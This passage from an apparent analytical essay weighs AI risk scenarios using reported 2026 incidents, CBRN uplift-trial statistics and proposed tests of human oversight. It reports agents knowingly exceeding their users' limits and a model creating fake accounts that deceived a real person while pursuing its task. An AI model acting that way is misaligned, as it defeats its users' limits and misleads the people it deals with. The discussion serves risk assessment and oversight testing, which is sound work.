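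Both camps should already have changed some of their scenario weights in response to the incidents of 2026. METR (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and by how deceptive it was. Overreach without deception, as in the four misconfigured tests, mainly supports the assigned-task scenario, so both camps should give that scenario more weight than they did a year ago. The fake accounts in AISI's test are harder to classify because the model deceived a real person but was apparently still trying to complete its task.

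For CBRN misuse, the best evidence would come from larger uplift trials that use practical tasks as well as written questions. Suppose 20 of 100 participants with AI complete a harmless laboratory task, compared with 10 of 100 without it. The 95% range for the difference would run from roughly zero to 20 percentage points, so the practical camp could reasonably remain unconvinced. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 7 to 13 points. That would be strong evidence that AI helps with that task, though an attacker would have to complete many others.

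Some other weights are easier to test. A hospital can switch off its AI systems for a day and measure how long staff take to restore normal service. An outside auditor can disable the filter in a closed copy of an AI company's system without warning and see whether anyone notices within a day, a month or eleven months.
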